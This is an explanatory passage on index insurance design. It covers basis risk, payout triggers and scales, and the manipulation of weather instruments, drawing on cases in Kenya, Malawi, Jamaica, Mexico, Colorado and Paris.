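| Policy | Correlation with losses | Ruinous seasons missed | Premium | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
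| Pays 50 in every mild loss, otherwise nothing | 0.72 | 4 of 4 | 19.5 | −119.5 |
| Pays 100 in every ruinous loss, otherwise nothing | 0.59 | 0 of 4 | 5.2 | −55.2 |

The example is extreme, but anyone who chose by correlation would pick the policy that pays nothing whenever the farm is ruined.

Two more useful measures are the share of severe losses the policy misses and the amount it pays in the worst years per dollar of premium. *Measuring Index Insurance Quality* (2017) builds on two such measures, the chance of a payment and the expected payout relative to the premium, each calculated separately for each level of loss. Morsink and colleagues propose a similar pair for disasters, called the probability of catastrophic basis risk and the catastrophic performance ratio.

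Data from India show why such tests are needed. Morsink and colleagues studied 270 weather-based crop insurance products in one Indian state over nine years, giving 2,430 cases. In 148 cases the harvest was catastrophic, with a yield of 30 percent of the average or less, and the policies paid little or nothing in 75 of these. They made significant payments after 49 percent of catastrophic harvests, compared with 35 percent of all other harvests. Not every payment in the second group was a windfall, because the classification counts even a yield of 40 percent of the average as "good".

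A badly chosen test can also make a policy look better than it is. Clarke gives the example of a government that wants to reduce the number of people below the poverty line. Suppose the farmer with the 100 seasons falls below the line whenever she ends up more than 50 down. Insurance then reduces her seasons in poverty from 20 to 6. But she is poorer in those six seasons than she would have been without insurance, which the count does not reflect. A government using this test might therefore subsidise a policy when the farmer would rather have the cash.

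The better tests need data on severe losses, which are rare. Thirty years of records might contain three harvests that bad. If the policy missed one of them, the estimated share of missed losses would be a third, but one different season could have made it zero or two thirds. Analysts can pool districts to get more cases, as Clarke did, but they must then assume that the districts are alike.

### What Kenyan herders still had to bear

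Jensen and colleagues had much better data for the livestock insurance in northern Kenya, whose index predicts animal deaths from satellite images of vegetation. The index and the losses are both death rates, so the researchers could compare the two directly. They surveyed 924 households in Marsabit in 2009 and returned every year until 2012. For the 736 households that took part in all four rounds and always had at least one animal, they examined what would have happened over eight half-year seasons if every household had insured its whole herd.

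Jensen, Barrett and Mude counted a household's loss as severe when more than 15 percent of its herd died in a season, the level at which the policy began to pay. To measure risk, they squared the part of each severe loss above 15 percent and averaged the results, so one very large loss weighs more than several moderate ones. They then repeated the calculation after subtracting the payouts. *Index insurance quality and basis risk* (2016), the published version of the study, reports that insured households still faced an average of 69 percent of their original risk from severe losses. Because of the squaring, this figure is not the share of dead animals that went uncompensated.

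The index predicted losses shared by a whole area fairly well, and removed about 63 percent of the risk from large shared losses. But in the 32 area averages that the researchers could check, it missed a severe shared loss four times and triggered a payout eight times when there was no such loss.

The greater problem was that large shared losses made up only about a fifth of the risk from severe losses. Drought caused 47 percent of livestock deaths, more than any other cause, but in the same drought one family might lose most of its herd while its neighbours lost few animals. The researchers tested whether herd size, family size, income and other characteristics explained these differences, and found that they were mostly random. Shared losses accounted for less than 15 percent of total risk in five of the 16 localities surveyed and more than 40 percent in four, so a policy that was a sensible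 purchase in one locality could be close to a gamble in another.

The Kenyan data also contain Clarke's worst case. In 16 of the 5,888 household-seasons (under 0.3 percent), an insured family would have lost nearly all its animals, and the premium would have exceeded the value of its remaining animals and its payout combined. The researchers estimate that most households would still have gained from insurance, even at the full commercial price. Their sample probably makes the herders' position look better than it was, because it leaves out families who had lost all their animals by the time of a survey. The designers had fitted this index to records of herd losses specifically to reduce basis risk, an advantage few other index policies have had.

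### Malawi and the wrong maize

Malawi's government bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an insurer linked to the African Union. The policy cost almost $5 million, according to *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report by the development charity ActionAid. The policy used a computer model to estimate from rainfall how many people a drought would affect. A severe drought followed, but the model's estimate was too low to trigger a payout.

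The main error was in the formula. African Risk Capacity found that the model assumed a maize variety that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, while most farmers had switched to one that takes 90. That season's rain came at especially bad times for the faster variety. VOA reported that the slower maize survived the drought.

After ARC corrected the crop in its model, the model produced a payout of about $8.1 million, which ARC announced on November 16, 2016 (EnviroNews Nigeria, *Drought*), long after the failed harvest. ActionAid blamed serious defects in the model, the data and the process. ARC rejected those findings and said the corrected result confirmed that its model was sound. The corrected result is weak evidence for that, because by then everyone knew what result the model ought to give.

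The correction got money to people who needed it, but once an insurer is willing to revise the formula after a drought, the payout depends on negotiation as well as rainfall. A government then has a reason to argue for whichever crop did worst. It would have been better to check before signing what farmers were growing. An evaluation published by the FCDO, Britain's foreign and development ministry, links the model's reliability problems to countries having too little time to adapt it before buying policies. It also found that the model improved over two to three years of refinement. In 2024, after another severe drought, Malawi received $11.2 million from a policy with the same insurer, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024).

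### Jamaica's two hurricanes

In 2024, the World Bank sold a $150 million catastrophe bond to protect Jamaica against hurricanes. It works like the bank's pandemic bonds, except that whether investors lose their money depends on a storm. The index is the air pressure at the storm's centre, which is lower in stronger hurricanes. The terms divide the map around the island into boxes and set a pressure threshold for each.

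Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica on July 3, 2024, as a Category 4 storm. It tore off roofs, flattened crops and cut power to much of the island, but the bond paid nothing because the central pressure did not fall below the threshold in any of the boxes the storm crossed. On October 28, 2025, Hurricane Melissa came ashore as a Category 5 storm with a central pressure of about 892 millibars, among the lowest ever recorded at landfall in the Atlantic, and the bond paid Jamaica the full $150 million.

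The Jamaican government had bought the bond for the most extreme storms and had other arrangements for lesser ones, including a regional insurance pool that did pay after Beryl. To a Jamaican whose house Beryl had damaged, the bond had still plainly failed. It did better when judged by the severe losses it missed, because the disaster it didn't pay for was far smaller than the one it did. Two storms are too few to show how reliable the bond is.

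Melissa also shows that a bond can trigger correctly and still cover little of the damage. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, and the full payout covered less than 2 percent of it. The bond would still get a perfect score on a test that measured only whether it paid.

### Irrigated hay in a dry spell

An index can pay people who have lost very little, an error that gets less attention than missed losses. Under the US Rainfall Index programme, growers of irrigated forage could collect when rainfall was low, even though most of their water came from a pump or canal. The USDA Office of Inspector General first described the problem in April 2015 and summarised it in a July 2019 audit report, *Annual Forage Program and Followup on Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage Program Recommendations*. The programme judged irrigated and unirrigated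 growers by the same rainfall criteria, so irrigated growers could receive more than the value of the hay they had lost.

Suppose a grower who irrigates has $100,000 of protection for April–May at 90 percent coverage. If the rainfall index is 72, he receives $20,000. His actual cost might be a few thousand dollars for extra pumping.

The Risk Management Agency responded by setting separate prices for irrigated and unirrigated hay from the 2016 crop year, and the auditors accepted this as an appropriate fix. Separate prices better estimate what an acre is worth, but they don't make irrigated hay depend on rain, so a low rainfall index can still trigger a payment to a grower whose field is green.

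The auditors had found the reverse error in Colorado and New Mexico in 2014, when growers could insure unirrigated hay as if it were as productive as irrigated hay. A related programme for forage planted each year kept the blended values for longer. The auditors found one unirrigated field insured at $478.06 an acre, when the soil's productivity justified $120.40. Even if the index had matched the rainfall on that field perfectly, the policy would have paid the grower about four times too much.

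## Setting the trigger and the payout scale

After choosing an index, an insurer has to decide at what reading payment starts, whether it then rises gradually or jumps, and where it stops. The insurer also has to set the period the index covers and the number of instruments used to measure it. These terms affect how well payouts match losses and determine how much someone could gain by producing a false reading.

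The trigger mainly affects the price. Suppose a season's rainfall is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100 mm, and a policy pays $1,000 for each millimetre below the trigger. With a trigger of 100 mm, the average payout is $25,000. Lowering the trigger to 80 mm cuts it to $9,000, but the farmer bears the first $20,000 of a drought loss. The lower trigger also makes tampering pointless in wetter seasons. If she can hide 5 mm of rain from the gauge, she gains only if the true total is below 85 mm.

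### Two contracts at the same price

The gradual contract pays $1,000 for each millimetre of rainfall below 100. A stepped alternative pays $50,000 whenever rainfall is below 75 mm and nothing otherwise. With the same rainfall, both cost the insurer $25,000 a season on average. The table shows what the farmer gains by hiding 5 mm, perhaps by covering the gauge during a shower. It also includes a compromise with five smaller steps and the same average cost.

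| Contract | True rainfall at which hiding 5 mm pays | Gain when it pays | Average gain if she does it every season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Anything above 50 mm | $5,000, or less if rainfall is under 55 mm | $4,750 |
| Five steps of $10,000, at 95, 85, 75, 65 and 55 mm | Up to 5 mm above any step | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| One step of $50,000, at 75 mm | 75 to 80 mm | $50,000 | $5,000 |

The averages are almost equal, so a farmer who had to decide before the season began would find the three contracts about equally tempting to tamper with. But she can usually watch the running total before deciding. Suppose the effort and the risk of prosecution make each act of tampering cost her the equivalent of $6,000. Tampering is then never worthwhile on the gradual contract. On the single-step contract, she can wait until the last week and act only if the total is heading for between 75 and 80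 mm. That happens in one season out of ten, and she then gains $44,000 after subtracting the cost of tampering.

The gradual contract does less well if tampering is cheap. If tampering costs $1,000, she would hide rain in nearly every season and gain about $3,760 a year on average. Under the single-step contract, she would gain $4,900 a year but corrupt the record in only one season in ten.

### How steep the scale can safely be

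Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, gives a more general argument against jumps. In the model, an entrepreneur sees a business's true profit before the investor does and can secretly borrow money to make it look higher. If each extra dollar of apparent profit costs the same amount to fake, the best contract never raises the entrepreneur's pay by more than that amount for each extra dollar.

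The same reasoning applies to a rain gauge. Suppose hiding rain costs the farmer $1,500 per millimetre. Under the single-step contract, a farmer with 80 mm of true rainfall would spend about $7,500 to hide 5 mm, collect $50,000 and keep $42,500. If the insurer instead offered to pay $42,500 at 80 mm, she would be just as well off, the insurer would save $7,500, and the gauge reading would be accurate. Doing the same at every rainfall total replaces the single step with a slope of $1,500 per millimetre, so the farmer can no longer profit from hiding rain.

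This works neatly only when each additional dollar costs the same to fake. If each one is harder to fake than the last, Lauzier finds that the best contract sometimes allows some manipulation, because steep rewards also make the entrepreneur work harder. A drought insurer has no such reason to allow it, since the farmer's work can't change the rainfall.

Other economists reach similar conclusions about flatter scales. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) show that a decision-maker should commit to relying less on data that become less informative the more strongly a decision depends on them. In *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, Crocker and Tennyson (2002) find that a liability insurer facing exaggerated claims should systematically underpay at the margin. Honest policyholders are then underpaid too. If the gradual drought contract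 paid $700 per millimetre instead of $1,000, hiding 5 mm would earn $3,500 instead of $5,000, but a farmer who lost $50,000 in a 50 mm season would receive only $35,000.

A cap on the payout limits how much someone can gain by heavily manipulating the measurement. If someone kept the rain gauge covered all season, it would record no rain, and the gradual contract would pay $100,000 without a cap and $50,000 with one. But the cap also stops the payout from rising for farmers whose losses keep growing.

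How much that matters depends on what the money is for. *Resilience-Oriented Parametric Insurance Design for Power Systems Under Extreme Weather* (2026) compares 400 simulated contracts that fund a power network's recovery, each with a few fixed payout levels. The best design had a premium of $244,400, compared with $477,300 for one designed by hand, and customers went without almost exactly the same amount of electricity under both. More money did little good once the useful emergency equipment was running. But payouts differed from those of an idealised indemnity policy by an average of $231,700, and were too small for some of the most expensive events.

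An insurer can also add a second condition to the trigger. FloodFlash, which sells flood cover, requires US customers to prove some damage before it pays, but doesn't require this in Britain, according to Avanzi and colleagues. They treat the rule as a way to reduce basis risk, but it would also stop a customer with a dry house from profiting from a false flood reading. Checking the proof of damage brings back a little of the claims work that an index was supposed to remove.

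### Averages and maximums

Averaging over several gauges, as the US Rainfall Index does, reduces the effect of each false reading. With four gauges, hiding 5 mm of rain at one would earn only $1,250 on the gradual scale.

Averaging over time has a similar effect. A heat policy might rely on one thermometer that takes a reading every ten minutes, or 144 a day. If someone warms the sensor by 5 °C during the hottest reading of the afternoon, the daily maximum rises by 5 °C, but the daily mean rises by only about 0.03 °C. To raise the mean by 5 °C, they would have to keep the sensor that much warmer all day. Cooler readings later in the day also can't lower a false maximum.

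A policy that paid when the daily maximum was too low would be much harder to cheat than one that paid when it was too high, since someone would have to keep the sensor cool through all the hottest hours.

However, extremes often cause the damage. Louaas and Picard (2022) note in *On the design of optimal parametric insurance* that hurricane models usually assume wind damage depends on the maximum local wind along the storm's track, and that damage can increase rapidly above a threshold. A daily average might barely reflect the hour in which a roof blew off. The highest hourly average is a reasonable compromise, because the ten-minute trick with the thermometer would raise it by only about 0.8 °C. Dividing a drought policy's season into phases also makes the index easier to manipulate, because 5 mm is a larger share of a three-week total than of a whole season's.

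### What optimal-design theory recommends

Economists have also worked out which payout scale best protects an honest policyholder. Louaas and Picard start from the expected loss given the readings, which they call the loss index. If the error in that estimate is unrelated to the readings, and the insurer charges more than the fair price, the best policy pays:

payout = expected loss − deductible, or nothing if the result is negative

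For example, with a deductible of $5,000, a reading that implies an expected loss of $30,000 pays $25,000. If the insurance is sold at the fair price, the deductible is zero.

Often the error does depend on the readings, because a severe drought might ruin one farm and spare the next. A cautious policyholder then wants more cover where the estimate is less certain. For one standard description of risk aversion and normally distributed errors, Louaas and Picard show that the insurer should add this amount to the expected loss before subtracting the deductible:

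½ × risk aversion × (standard deviation of the error)²

Suppose two readings both imply an expected loss of $20,000, but the standard deviation is $5,000 for one and $15,000 for the other. With risk aversion of 0.0001 per dollar, the amounts added to the expected loss are $1,250 and $11,250, so the payout should be $10,000 higher for the less certain reading. If uncertainty grows with the severity of the drought, the payout should therefore rise faster than the expected loss, whereas concern about tampering would favor a flatter scale.

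Maier and Scherer (2025), in *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance*, look for the payment that minimises the mismatch directly. They square the difference between payout and loss, and allow underpayment to count for more than overpayment. Their answer is a conditional expectile of the loss. An expectile is a lopsided version of the mean. The mean is the number y that makes the average squared error as small as possible, and the expectile at level γ (between 0 and 1) is the y that minimises:

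γ × average of (shortfall)² + (1 − γ) × average of (excess)²

The shortfall is the amount by which the loss exceeds y, and the excess is the amount by which y exceeds the loss; each is zero when the other is positive. At γ = 0.5, the expectile is the ordinary mean. "Conditional" means that the calculation uses only the losses that occur at a given index reading or, for a policy with one fixed payment, when the index has triggered.

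Suppose that whenever the index triggers, the farmer has lost either $50,000 or nothing, with equal probability, so her mean loss is $25,000. If she minds a shortfall as much as an overpayment twice its size, γ is 0.8 and the best payment is $40,000.

None of this theory allows for manipulation. Louaas and Picard say that parametric insurance eliminates moral hazard. Maier and Scherer take the trigger as given and recommend avoiding large jumps because customers expect small changes in the index to have small effects, not to prevent manipulation. Their follow-up, *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance* (2026), derives the weight on underpayment from the buyer's risk aversion and the premium, with the index and trigger "assumed to be outside the policyholder's control". *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (Niakh, 2026) designs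 an index for German solar farms and calls it "immune to manipulation or moral hazard" because it uses only public weather data. Using public data doesn't make an index immune, because anyone who can reach a public rain gauge can cover it.

The omission matters most where losses jump. If maize failed completely below 75 mm of rain and was unharmed above it, the best-fitting payout scale would have a step at 75 mm, which is where a farmer watching the running total would want one.

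### Hurricane Patricia and the 920-millibar step

Mexico's experience shows that a lot can depend on a step in the payout scale even when nobody cheats. In 2012, Mexico issued a catastrophe bond, like Jamaica's later one, to support its disaster fund, Fonden. One $100 million portion covered Pacific hurricanes, with the storm's central pressure as the index. The summary of terms in the World Bank's *Mexico MultiCat Bond* (2013) gives a 50 percent payout between 920 and 932 millibars (mb) and a full payout at 920 mb, so exactly 920 falls in both bands. The rating agency S&P, in a statement reported by Insurance Journal (2015), put the full payout at 920 mb or below and the half payout at 921 to 932.

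Hurricane Patricia came ashore in Jalisco on October 23, 2015. The US National Hurricane Center estimated at the time that its landfall pressure was exactly 920 mb.

According to Artemis' *NHC's Patricia pressure uncertainty could be unhelpful for MultiCat*, the bond's documents specified NOAA's "best track", a reconstruction of the storm's path and strength made after the event, rather than that first estimate. The center's final report, *Hurricane Patricia* (Kimberlain, Blake and Cangialosi, 2016), raised the landfall pressure to 932 mb, with an uncertainty of 2 to 3 mb. This figure was inferred from a handful of readings near the coast, including 934.2 mb at an automated station at Playa Cuixmala and 937.8 mb measured by a storm chaser a couple of nautical miles inland.

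The payout also depended on an estimate of the storm's pressure at the edge of the bond's zone, just offshore, where it was lower than at landfall. The firm calculating the payout had to interpolate linearly between the landfall figure and the previous point on the track, at 878 mb. Artemis' *MultiCat Mexico 2012 Class C cat bond notes officially a 50% loss* cites an unnamed source who did the same calculation and got about 923 mb. Mexico received $50 million. By that source's estimate, a landfall pressure 3 mb lower, still within the stated uncertainty, would have given about 920.5 mb at the edge, half a millibar above the threshold for another $50 million.

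The same uncertainty would have mattered far less with a gradual scale. If the payout had risen evenly from nothing at 938 mb to $100 million at 914 mb, each millibar would have been worth about $4.2 million, and the payout at 923 mb would have been $62.5 million.

The decision took about three and a half months. Artemis reports an apparent time limit, after which the original landfall data would have applied and a full payout would have been much more likely. A slower report from the hurricane center could therefore have cost investors $50 million, even if the evidence had been the same.

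The storm chaser was Josh Morgerman, an amateur who films hurricanes. According to the risk-modelling company Moody's RMS (2017), one of his readings had already affected the same bond a year earlier, when Hurricane Odile struck Cabo San Lucas. The airport's weather sensors had failed, and his reading of 943.1 mb, taken at a Holiday Inn Express, was the only pressure measurement at landfall. The official estimate became 941 mb and the bond paid nothing, although Odile caused more than $1.2 billion in insured losses. Without his reading, the estimate at the edge of the zone might have been low enough for a $50 million payout. Patricia, which did trigger a payout, hit a sparsely populated coast and did much less damage.

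Nothing suggests that Morgerman had a financial interest in either reading, but Moody's RMS asks what would have happened if he had also been an investor. Artemis' *NHC puts Patricia landfall at 932mb, suggests 50% MultiCat loss at least* reports that the notes traded at 20 cents per dollar of principal after the storm, before the final report came out. A buyer at that price would have got back 50 cents if the pressure came in at 921 mb, and nothing at 920 mb.

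## Guarding the instruments and records

Rainfall insurance pays according to a gauge reading, and a farmer can lower that reading by putting a cake pan over the gauge. The instrument often stands unattended in a field or near an airport fence. Farmers from Colorado spent months blocking and disconnecting gauges to collect drought insurance. In April 2026, a thermometer at a Paris airport jumped by several degrees on two evenings, and gamblers who had bet on unlikely temperatures won thousands of dollars.

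### The rain-gauge fraud in Colorado and Kansas

Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers raised cattle and grew forage near Springfield, in the dry southeastern corner of Colorado. Their federal insurance paid when the US Rainfall Index was low, whether or not the grass had grown. According to The Colorado Sun, such a policy might cost $200 for each $2,000 of possible payout, before the subsidy. The premium was not due until the end of the season, so a payout could cover the farmer's share. If rain fell on the fields but not into the gauges, a farmer would get both a good crop and a payout.

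The gauges sent a signal only when it rained. Water ran through a funnel into a tiny bucket, which tipped after collecting a hundredth of an inch of rain and closed an electrical circuit. A plugged funnel or a cut wire therefore left the same record as a dry day.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado dates the tampering to between July 2016 and June 2017 (*Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*). Esch covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, and detached the buckets and tipped them over. Jagers usually laid a disc blade from a farm implement over a gauge in Lamar. Esch's farmhand, Mark Fox, had his own sector of gauges to cover just before storms. In March 2017, Jagers's son put a cake pan over the Springfield gauge. The pan was gone when he came back after the storm, and he presumed someone had noticed.

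Weather service staff had seen storm clouds pass over gauges that recorded nothing. Technicians found cut wires in Syracuse, Kansas, on New Year's Day 2017, and by the end of April they had filed more than a dozen repair tickets for problems such as silicone plugs, metal plates and baking pans. Jennifer Stark, who ran the service's Pueblo office, told the Sun that it hadn't occurred to her or her staff that people were responsible. USDA investigators had separately seen warning signs in the insurance data before they contacted the weather office in early 2017.

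By the end of June, the conspirators had collected about $3 million. Fox later extorted money from Esch in return for keeping quiet, but then became a whistleblower. He said the tampering went back to at least 2010, but statutes of limitations hindered prosecutors when they looked into other years.

Esch and Jagers pleaded guilty. Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six, and the court ordered them to pay a combined $3.1 million in restitution. They also agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle civil claims, without admitting liability beyond their guilty pleas. Jagers's son received three years of probation. Fox died in 2023 after escaping from jail, and his estate was due about $500,000 as the whistleblower's share.

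The two men therefore owed $6.6 million after a fraud that had brought in about $3 million. In purely financial terms, the fraud would still look worthwhile to anyone who put the chance of getting caught below about 45 percent. The methods were also crude. A cake pan or a funnel full of silicone is hard to explain away once a technician finds it, and more careful tampering might never have appeared in the repair records.

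### Why the overpayments stood

The USDA Office of Inspector General found 12 gauges with substantially inaccurate readings in crop years 2016 and 2017. NOAA, which owned the data, found evidence of tampering in 11 of them. Its officials told the auditors about holes made with drills and shotguns, as well as the silicone and cake pans. The auditors also describe a gauge that showed no rain for eight months while nearby gauges recorded some, but they left open whether anyone had tampered with it.

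Annual Forage, the related programme for forage planted each year, overpaid producers in one state by at least $8.52 million for crop year 2017. Three producers received about $3.54 million of that. Because a false reading lowers the index for everyone insured in the area, some of the rest probably went to farmers who didn't know anything was wrong.

According to NOAA officials, the tampering began as early as mid-to-late 2015. The Risk Management Agency said it knew nothing about it until an outside company warned it in December 2016. The agency had no system for spotting odd readings, and outsiders had reported every instance of tampering that the auditors reviewed. Agency officials also told the auditors that they did not realise what had happened until producers had received payments for 2016 and 2017. That is hard to reconcile with the December warning, which came before the damage that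 technicians found in the spring of 2017. At the least, the agency had no procedure for acting on a warning before it paid.

The auditors recommended recovering the $8.52 million, but the agency refused. To recover it, the agency would have had to change the final index for every producer in the affected areas. Under section 8(e) of the policy, a final index, once published, is "conclusively presumed to be accurate and will not be changed". The agency couldn't change it even with a photograph of silicone in the funnel. It expected to lose in court, and the auditors accepted its position. Prosecutors could still recover money from Esch and Jagers because they were pursuing the two men for fraud, which didn't require changing the index.

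### Two warm evenings in Paris

Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events, including each day's highest temperature in Paris. Until mid-April 2026, it settled those bets on readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle airport run by Météo-France, the national weather service. Euronews (2026) reports that the readings depended on a single sensor near the airport's perimeter.

At about 7 p.m. on April 6, the temperature reading jumped to 22 °C, after averaging 18 °C all afternoon, and then dropped back. On the evening of April 15, it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, and humidity fell sharply at about the same time, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each spike set the day's high. Bettors placed roughly $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, with more than double the usual volume for each day.

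Reports of the first winner's profit range from $14,000 (*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim) to almost €30,000 (Euronews). The second winner's profit is better documented. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader staked $119 against a high of 18 °C and made a $21,398 profit. Those odds imply a chance of about half a percent for the winning outcome. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet. The trader later deleted the account.

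The bets paid all or nothing based on the day's maximum temperature, so a few warm minutes were enough to win. A trader could also wait until evening, when the day's high looked settled and a bet on a higher one cost very little.

No one disputes the spikes, and Bubblemaps found no other station in the area that recorded the second one. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging tampering with an automated data-processing system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on "physical findings" on one of its instruments and on an analysis of sensor data. Polymarket switched to readings from another airport, Paris–Le Bourget, on April 19.

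Nobody has publicly established who caused the spikes, how they did it, or whether the winning traders were involved. The popular explanation, a battery-powered hair dryer, began as speculation on online forums. The headline of Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* attributes that explanation to the weather service, but the statement it quotes doesn't mention a hair dryer. The article also quotes a member of Infoclimat, a French weather association, who blamed abnormal readings on work on the station's shelter.

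The drop in humidity is a useful clue because a heat source near the sensor would lower the humidity reading, while altering only the temperature record would not. Air that warms from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without gaining moisture loses roughly a quarter of its relative humidity. If there was a heat source, it was a side route, like the cold vent aimed at the office thermostat, and a later calibration test might have found nothing wrong.

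The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4, 2026, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, France's gambling regulator. On July 16, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling. ANJ also said investigators had found that Polymarket had no system for verifying users' identities, which presumably makes it harder to link a winning account to a person at an airport fence. The investigation was still open at the end of August, Météo-France told Claims Journal (2026).

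### Instruments built before the money arrived

NOAA began collecting its rain-gauge readings in the 1940s, and the USDA started basing insurance on them in 2007. The auditors wrote that in doing so the insurance agency had "monetized rainfall measurements and introduced additional risks". In Paris, pilots and air traffic controllers used the airport readings to choose runways and plan take-offs. A false reading could endanger an aircraft, but hardly anyone could profit from one until people could bet on the temperature.

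Engineers who maintain such instruments mostly worry about frayed wires and dirty sensors. Those faults occur at odd times and push readings in different directions, so their errors partly cancel out over a season or a network. Someone who tampers with an instrument introduces errors that all favour them, at the times when a small change pays most. Stark had seen no other case of gauge tampering in 31 years at the weather service, so it was reasonable that her staff usually looked for a broken part.

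More money now depends on these instruments. Kalshi, another prediction market, told Claims Journal that trading in its weather and climate contracts had risen 500 percent in 2026 and was heading for $1.1 billion a year. It also said farmers were buying contracts that pay out in heat waves, to cover their losses. On April 16, a week before the Paris complaint made international news, Carrier Management (2026) reported critics' fears that weather betting would lead people to sabotage weather stations.

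Having money at stake can also improve the data. *Weather data scrutiny spurs government efficiency* (2013) describes University of Michigan research on 24 US cities where the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced contracts that paid according to airport temperatures. The National Weather Service's data became more accurate in those cities once trading began. Because the contracts were introduced in several waves, the researchers could compare stations that had them with stations that didn't.

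The difference may be who loses from a false reading and whether they are watching. In Paris, traders and amateur meteorologists questioned the data. So did Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies weather data for index insurance and who was monitoring the airport station for clients. Under the US rainfall programme, a false drought cost insurers and taxpayers money, but the people most likely to know how much rain had fallen were the farmers receiving the payouts.

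### Checking one station against others

Comparing a station with its neighbours would probably have been enough in Paris. Kalshi adopted such a check in August 2026 through a partnership with The Weather Company, which compares the reading with nearby stations and a weather model and screens out physically implausible values before Kalshi settles a contract.

Rain is harder to check than temperature because a storm can soak one gauge and miss the next. Suppose a working gauge stays dry in one out of five storms that wet all its neighbours. A single dry reading then means little. But if the storms are independent, five in a row would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 times, so a blocked gauge should be detectable after a few weeks. An eight-month dry spell at one station should have stood out long before it ended.

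The comparison fails if someone tampers with the neighbours too. If a group hid a fifth of the rain at all four stations behind an index, a true value of 100 would become 80, low enough for a payout at 90 percent coverage, and the four gauges would still agree. The check also misses small changes at a single station. On a contract that pays according to the whole degree, a few tenths can decide the winner, and no weather model is accurate enough to rule out a change that small. A stricter check would reject more genuine readings, such as those from a "heat burst", a sharp evening rise in temperature and fall in humidity that a dying thunderstorm occasionally causes.

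After the audit fieldwork on the US programme, NOAA's Climate Prediction Center introduced a quality-control process and began sending its findings to the Risk Management Agency. Under the system that officials described to the auditors, automated checks, either agency or an outsider can put a suspicious gauge on a list, which removes it from the data until someone investigates and clears it. This protects the index from a gauge that reads zero for months, but it creates a smaller opening for abuse. A farmer who wanted a lower index might try to get the wettest gauge in the area excluded, perhaps by damaging it so that it recorded too much.

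### Using several independent sources

An insurer can also build the index from several sources, so that a false reading does less harm even if nobody detects it. How much less depends on how the insurer combines them. Suppose five thermometers around a city correctly read 18.1, 18.2, 18.3, 18.4 and 18.6 °C, and someone heats the second one to 22 °C. The average rises by about 0.8 °C, but the median, the middle value, rises only from 18.3 to 18.4 °C. To push the median far from the true readings, the cheat would have to tamper with three of the five thermometers.

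Esch and his accomplices tampered with many gauges, so adding stations helps most when each one is hard to tamper with. The sources must also use separate instruments. Three websites that all republish the airport's reading would all have shown 22 °C. The Weather Company uses data from more than 400,000 personal weather stations as well as government observations. Few people could corrupt a large share of those stations, but a trader could easily own one, so it is safer to rely on many of them together than to let one settle a disagreement between other sources. Rainfall estimates from radar or satellites would be harder for a farmer to change, although they usually need ground gauges for calibration.

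The USDA Risk Management Agency cited several reasons for switching the US index to rainfall data from the National Centers for Environmental Information in 2026. The new source offered easier access to the data, dedicated staff to answer the agency's questions, a consistent release schedule and the option to add stations over time, which the old source did not allow. The agency did not present the switch as a response to fraud.

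Easier access might also help outsiders notice a suspicious figure. The USDA Risk Management Agency set August 31, 2026, as the date for changing the data used in the pasture, beekeeping and shellfish programmes. Annual Forage, where the audited overpayments occurred, keeps the old data for the rest of the 2027 crop year, according to the agency's *Rainfall Index*.

### Fences, waiting periods and fallback sources

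Physical security makes tampering harder for strangers. Locks, cameras and a fence would have stopped someone from casually covering the Springfield gauge, and Stark's colleagues discussed fencing it. But the Sun calls it impractical to fortify the hundreds of gauges across the western United States, some of which volunteers tend on private land. When its photographer visited the government compound near Springfield in August 2024, the gates were wide open. A fence also doesn't stop gunfire or an employee with a key. The Paris station was at an international airport, although its sensor may have been easier to reach because it was near the perimeter.

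A cheaper protection would be to have each gauge send a signal every hour, even in dry weather, so that a cut wire would show up as missing data instead of a dry spell. The signal would not reveal a cake pan placed over the gauge, because the electronics underneath would still be working.

A delay before settlement gives people time to find problems that automatic checks miss. Infoclimat's members flagged the first Paris spike to Météo-France, so even a day's wait might have let Polymarket investigate before paying. In Colorado, months passed between the tampering and the discovery of its full extent, and for much of that time the evidence was in repair tickets that the insurance agency apparently didn't see. A waiting period is useful only if someone with the authority to stop a payment reads the maintenance records before it ends.

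Delaying payment hurts an honest farmer who needs to buy hay. The Risk Management Agency expects the new rainfall data to speed up payments, which would help ranchers but may leave less time to check the data.

The parties should name a fallback source in the contract before the season starts, in case a reading is missing or someone rejects it. Afterwards, each will prefer whichever station suits them. Polymarket's move to Le Bourget kept the betting going, but according to NPR the new source was again a device at one airport, so it had the same weakness as the suspect sensor it replaced.

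A fallback instrument can give someone a reason to break the main one. A drought contract might pay $1,000 for each millimetre of rain below 100 mm. If the named gauge is heading for 105 mm and the fallback gauge for 90 mm, a farmer gains $10,000 by disabling the named gauge. The insurer can reduce this incentive by adjusting for the usual difference between the two stations, or by using the fallback readings only for the missing days instead of the whole season. Neither method removes it entirely, since the farmer may know which gauge got less rain on a given day.

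### Correcting a published reading

Section 8(e) prevented the agency from correcting the index after the Colorado fraud, but the clause is sensible because it lets a rancher spend a payout on feed without worrying that the government will revise the rainfall data and ask for the money back. It also stops anyone from reopening the index by finding a gauge with a more favorable reading. Without such a rule, a payout would depend partly on negotiation, as Malawi's did.

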